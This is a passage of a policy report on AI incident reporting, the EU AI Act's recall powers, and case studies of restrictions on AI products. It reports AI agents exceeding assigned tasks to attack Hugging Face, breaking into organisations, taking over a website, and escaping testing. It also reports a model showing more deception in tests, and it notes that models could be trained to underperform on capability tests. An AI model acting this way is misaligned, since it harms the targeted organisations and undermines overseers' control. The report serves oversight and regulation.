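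Near misses may go unreported because staff see a control that worked and move on, for example when an access check stops an agent from deleting files. OpenAI's staff similarly underestimated the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. In other internal cases, such as the Medicare breach, nobody noticed anything until the company reviewed old runs. Such reviews give a minimum count, because reviewers can find only events that the logs recorded and that they thought to look for.

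Successful misuse is probably the hardest to count. If a classifier blocks a clumsy request for attack code, the company has a record of it. A skilled attacker may make the same request look like routine security work, or use an open-weight model instead. The victim of a theft may not know that AI was involved. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless users. Babic and colleagues compare unreported problems with crime statistics, which count arrests rather than offences.

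News-based monitors are likely to miss incidents in countries that journalists rarely cover, but it is hard to measure how many. If a monitor has no entries for a country, there may have been no incidents there, or no local news stories to draw on.

### How AI companies and regulators could measure the gap

Some of these shares could be measured directly. For example, a company could stage 100 rule-breaking runs among its agents' ordinary work without telling the people who monitor the agents. If the monitors flagged 30, the company would estimate the noticing step at 0.3, at least for that kind of misbehaviour. This would probably be an upper limit, because real incidents might be harder to spot than staged ones.

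Matching two lists would also work for some kinds of incident. An investigator could take intrusions that victims had traced to AI agents and check how many the developer had already found in its own logs. METR used similar reasoning to check how complete its transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were.

The same method would be misleading if applied to the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. Both depend largely on news stories, so an incident that makes headlines is likely to appear in both. Their overlap would make each look more complete than it is. Neither is likely to include an incident that no journalist covers, so such incidents would barely affect the estimate.

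Complaints from patients or users can be a useful second source. Wei and Heim cite a study of emergency departments in which health workers were the most useful source of new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also identified some. The AI equivalent would be to compare a company's incident list with its customers' complaints. A deployer may know that an AI system wrongly rejected a loan application even if the provider's logs show nothing unusual.

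### Motives for reporting too little or too much

Companies may hide incidents to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Google's silence about Gemini's break-ins may be an example. Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent, because an incident may drive customers to a competitor or delay a product.

Evidence from medicine suggests that practical obstacles can matter more than fear. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* reports a survey of 210 Ghanaian pharmacists on why side effects go unreported. About 66% blamed a lack of reporting forms, and 43% blamed heavy workloads and lack of time. About 26% mentioned uncertainty about the cause, 25% fear of legal consequences, and 24% bad publicity for the pharmacy. AI developers have more staff and more to lose than a pharmacist, so legal and commercial fears probably weigh more heavily on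 them. Even so, a short form and an obvious place to send it would remove some of the practical obstacles.

Reporters can also report too much. Only two of the 943 reports on AI devices were classed as deaths, and in both cases the person reporting the death had no reason to think the device was involved. In another case, the company HeartFlow reported an injury after its heart test wrongly gave a patient a negative result. Its own investigation found that an analyst, rather than the software, had made the mistake. If companies face penalties for reporting too little but none for reporting too much, their lawyers will tend to recommend reporting everything.

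Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a broad or ambiguous duty to report may discourage reporting or swamp the system with poor and inconsistent data. They recommend starting with a narrow legal duty to report clearly defined, severe events, along with voluntary reporting of less serious harm.

Over-reporting usually harms early warning less than under-reporting does, because officials can set aside a trivial report but cannot examine one they never received. Language models can now help sort large numbers of reports, if the reports contain the necessary facts.

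The proposal by Gailmard and colleagues sensibly limits the burden on reporters, but it mostly affects the last two steps, when somebody already suspects that AI was involved. To find out about events nobody had noticed, a regulator would have to look for them, for instance by requiring regular random checks of companies' logs.

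## When AI incidents have led to restrictions

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission take a model off the market, but does not require it to consider doing so after an incident report. Most restrictions that companies and governments have placed on AI so far had causes other than incident reports, such as press coverage, lawsuits or tests before release.

### The EU route from report to recall

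Suppose a company tells the EU's AI Office that criminals used its model to shut down a hospital's computers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to report this, but the Act does not say what the Office must do with the report. Four other articles set out what the Office and the Commission can do.

Under *Article 90*, the scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that at least a simple majority of them must agree, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The Commission may then use its other powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

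*Article 91* lets the Commission ask a company for documents and other information. The company has to answer, and the Commission can fine it for a wrong, incomplete or misleading reply. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

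*Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers what customers already have. Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a company that refuses. If the company offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission may make them binding and close the case.

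Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. Oddly, a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". As the article is worded, the Commission could recall a model it had never evaluated, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a severe step.

The table compares these powers with the procedure for new drugs.

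| Stage | New drugs | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| First review | The drugs agency must write an initial report if it, the Commission or most member states suspect a Union-wide risk | The panel may send an alert, and the Commission may request information |
| Full assessment | The Commission has 2 weeks to decide whether to request one, and the scientists normally have 6 weeks to finish it | The AI Office may evaluate the model, with no deadline |
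| Decision | The Commission must adopt a control or explain why none is needed | The Commission may request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and need not explain a decision not to |

The drug procedure has no deadline for starting, but once it starts, somebody has to act at each stage. Under Articles 90 to 93, only the company has to do anything. The AI Office could ignore ten reports about the same model without breaking these rules.

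One argument for this freedom is that a fixed timetable would force the Office to spend its few staff on weak reports. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But the Commission could keep its discretion over recalls and still accept a deadline for deciding whether to evaluate a model after a serious report. If it then chose to do nothing, it would at least have to state its reasons.

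### National powers over risky AI systems

National authorities have less choice under *Article 79*, which covers AI systems, meaning products such as recruitment software, rather than the general-purpose models that some of them are built on. An authority with sufficient reason to consider that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days.

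If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and tell the other member states. If neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must then take appropriate measures too. Evidence from one country can therefore lead to restrictions across the EU, as can happen with a drug.

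Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but it probably covers few systems now. The Act's preamble, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, describes Article 79 as a procedure for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that present a risk and break the transparency rules. Until the first rules on high-risk systems take effect in December 2027, authorities can probably use it only for prohibited systems and those that break the transparency rules.

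### What the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had been asked about security, access for outside evaluators, and how they monitor models in use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she would not name the developers. The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright.

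On 11 September, the day outside researchers published their findings on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. At that point the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

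Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received information requests from the EU AI Office. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen described the requests in a speech in Dublin but did not name the companies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

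Sources differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. Euronews wrote that the EU "is investigating" the two companies. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) had also reported an investigation, into the takeover of the German website by OpenAI's agents, but the spokesperson it quoted said only that the Commission was monitoring the situation closely. In early December the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

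The AI Office sent requests to both companies, and both replied. By 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, found a breach or restricted a model.

The accounts also conflict on what OpenAI had reported. Cornelißen writes that on 7 September the Commission confirmed an incident report about the German website, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that case. The spokesperson may have been referring to the report about Hugging Face.

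Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act, because the incidents happened in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. The official's position is narrower than the Commission's statement to Tech Policy Press that the duties on systemic risk begin with a model's training. The narrower position is easier to defend in court, but it means the Commission would enforce the rules on testing only after a model had escaped.

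The scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the panel's experts warned that leading companies had inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported. The Commission's page on the panel lists the meeting but no qualified alert. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission expected to rely on such alerts until its own powers began.

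### Cruise's driverless permits

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked but struck her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says the video it saw at the meeting ended before the dragging, which it heard about later from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. It concluded that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

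Cruise was legally required to report the crash to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, but its first reports left out the dragging. NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million. An incident report's usefulness depends heavily on such details. Without the dragging, the crash looked mainly like the human driver's fault, and regulators could not see that the software might move a car while someone was trapped underneath.

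The DMV could also act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, and officials only had to suspend it. The EU and California do not require AI developers to have a permit for a general-purpose model, so a regulator there would have to build a case for withdrawing the model.

### Grok's image editing and Character.AI's limits for minors

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so journalists and officials could see the abuse, which is impossible when someone misuses a chatbot in private.

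On 9 January 2026, Grok's developer, xAI, limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this merely made users pay for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within the next two days, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes, including for paying users. Reporters soon found that Grok's separate app could still produce such images.

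Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, took much longer to act. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots, and his mother sued the company that October. Her complaint quoted some of the conversations, making public evidence that usually stays in a company's logs. Other families also sued. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers and some parental controls. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

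The company agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The lawsuits probably influenced the restriction, because they kept the case in the news and made it riskier for the company to leave the product unchanged.

### Two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says this followed a review of national security concerns, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s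 advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards.

The government gave national security as its reason, which is too broad to show whether the order rested on test results, intelligence or a particular event. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not published its framework for such decisions by October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. When the EU bans a drug, by contrast, anyone can read the scientists' assessment and argue with it.

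Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI may have judged the new model more strictly because of that attack, but this is a guess. The attack had already led to one restriction inside the company. OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind the attack by 23 July, three days after discovering that its own agents were responsible.

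### What prompted each restriction

| Case | Trigger | Decision-maker | Delay from event to decision | What the decision restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A crash, and a dispute over what Cruise had disclosed | California DMV | 22 days | Driving without a safety driver |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Deaths, lawsuits, press coverage and regulators' questions | The company | 20 months from the first death to lead to a lawsuit | Open-ended chats for under-18s |
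| Grok, January 2026 | Public images, press coverage and government pressure | xAI and X | About 3 weeks | Sexualised edits of real people |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | National security concerns | US Commerce Department | Cannot be calculated without a dated event | Use by foreign nationals, which became a shutdown for everyone |
| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | The company | 12 days from the start of the attack | All use of the models |
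| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests before release | The company | No outside event | Release of the model |

No restriction in the table resulted mainly from an official incident report. The Cruise case comes closest, because the company had to report its crash, but the DMV relied on video it obtained separately. Grok's users exposed the problem by posting the images. In the Character.AI case, families brought the evidence to court. OpenAI stopped its research models after Hugging Face's disclosure and before any regulator asked it to.

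The table covers a small, hand-picked set of cases, so it can't show how often each kind of evidence leads to a restriction. It also leaves out the far more numerous incidents that led to no restriction. But it suggests that incident reports matter less when the harm is already public, and that they would be most useful for harm that only the company can see.

Companies made four of the six decisions. A company can act within days because it controls the product, but it can also reverse the decision at any time. An EU drug ban takes far longer, and a seller cannot reverse it.

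### Controlling a molecule and controlling a capability

A law can name the drug 3-MMC, and a chemist in any country can check whether a powder contains it. The molecule will be the same in ten years. The ability to break into computer networks is much harder to restrict this way. It is a matter of degree, since every capable model can find some software flaws. A company's security staff also need the same skill as an attacker.

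A capability is rarely confined to one model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its customers could turn to models from OpenAI or Google. Those models may have been less capable, but a user with a harmful purpose needed only one that was good enough. After a drug is banned, a seller has to find a new molecule, whereas someone who wants to misuse AI may only need to open an account with another company.

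The capability will also usually return in the next model, because developers build successors with similar data and methods and try to make them better at the same tasks. In its letter lifting the June order, the Commerce Department referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An order that names a family of models might cover later versions, but a company could give the next model a different name, and the order would not affect competitors.

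Lawmakers could instead write a rule that covers any model with a defined capability, such as completing a set of simulated network attacks without human help. Like a generic drug ban, the rule would cover a whole family, including every company's models and their successors. But testing a model for a capability is less reliable than checking a molecule for a core structure, because the test may miss abilities that appear only when the model has better tools. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, so regulators would need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly.

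AI is easier to control than drugs in that a company that hosts its own model can block a dangerous use for all its customers with one update, whereas nobody can alter a drug after selling it. Restrictions on AI can therefore be much narrower than a ban, and a company can remove them quickly if they turn out to be mistaken.

### Restricting a model, a feature, a user group or access

Withdrawing a whole model is the simplest restriction to explain but the most disruptive, because it stops harmless uses along with dangerous ones, as Anthropic's customers found in June. It makes most sense when the danger is spread across much of what the model does, or when nobody yet knows which of its abilities are dangerous. OpenAI had good reason to shut down its research models completely, because it didn't understand why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

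A company can instead restrict a feature, as X did with Grok's image editing. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic said that the model would fall back to an older one, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). A feature restriction leaves most of the model available, but it depends on software that can recognise the restricted task. That software can err by sending a programmer's ordinary bug fixes to the older model, or by missing a restricted task that an attacker has reworded.

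Limits on particular groups of users work only if the company knows who its users are. Character.AI needed a way to tell a 15-year-old from an adult, and any such check will let some minors through and block some adults. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models down for Americans too, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell the two groups apart. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they now need controls based on nationality. Such controls would be intrusive, and a foreign user could still borrow an American's account.

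Regulators can also attach conditions to access. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. A comparable rule for AI might let only vetted security companies use a model's full hacking abilities, or require a person to approve each action an agent takes outside its own network. Such conditions suit incidents where the setup was a large part of the problem. In Anthropic's three intrusions, for example, closing an internet connection would have helped more than weakening the models.

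None of these options works well once a developer has published a model's weights. A regulator can order the developer to take down the files, and websites to stop hosting them, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep using and sharing it. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but copies that other users had uploaded remained available. A takedown may still reduce casual use, as a drug ban may. To work well, a restriction therefore has to come before publication, and evidence from later incidents can affect only the next release.

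### How decisions compare with model releases

The formal procedure that banned 3-MMC took sixteen months. Because a drug does not change while officials deliberate, the ban covered the same molecule that Swedish customs had seized in 2012. An AI product, however, may change several times in sixteen months.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 97 days later, and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after that. At that average pace, OpenAI would release about seven more versions during a procedure as long as the one for 3-MMC.

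Compared with those intervals, some AI decisions were fast. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 22 days, and X restricted Grok in about three weeks. In both cases, the harm was obvious once the evidence was available, and the decision-maker already controlled the permit or the product. Character.AI took 20 months, long enough for about ten releases at OpenAI's pace.

The EU's response to the Hugging Face attack has also taken longer than a release cycle. The attack began on 11 July, and the Commission was still assessing replies 146 days later, on 4 December. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the Commission had then restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in the attack that OpenAI has named, many customers would probably have moved to its successors anyway.

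The number of releases can make the problem look bigger than it is, because some new versions differ little from the last and evidence about one may still apply to the next. The Commission can also make a company's commitments binding, such as a commitment to isolate its test systems, and these could apply to every model the company tests. An order about how a company tests or monitors its models will usually stay useful for longer than one that names a single model.

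### Do incidents come too late?

Critics of relying on incidents argue that an incident can show a capability only after someone has used it, when thousands of people may already have access to the model. The regulator then has to hear about the event, work out which model was used and decide what to do. Meanwhile, competitors may have developed the same capability, and someone may have published the weights of a model that has it.

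The argument is most persuasive where the first harm could be the worst. A dangerous drug usually harms people one at a time, so the first few poisonings can warn a regulator before many more people take it. A model that helped someone release an engineered virus might cause no smaller incidents first. A regulator that waited for an incident would then learn of the capability only from the disaster itself. Tests before release can give earlier warning, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

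Defenders reply that developers need incidents to correct their tests. Cruise had tested its cars for years, but the crash exposed a dangerous manoeuvre that it had to fix with a software recall of 950 vehicles. OpenAI had not designed its cybersecurity exercises to test whether hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company, but they did, and developers can now test for that.

Incidents can also justify rules that would otherwise rest on speculation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. In Europe, the AI Office used its first requests to ask whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to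 Constantin. A company could have called that question hypothetical before the summer of 2026.

This reply depends on smaller events coming first and on somebody taking them seriously. OpenAI had such warnings before the Hugging Face attack but let its tests continue. Incidents involving misbehaving agents can therefore come early enough to help. But a regulator would be unwise to wait for an incident when the risk is biological weapons or when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.
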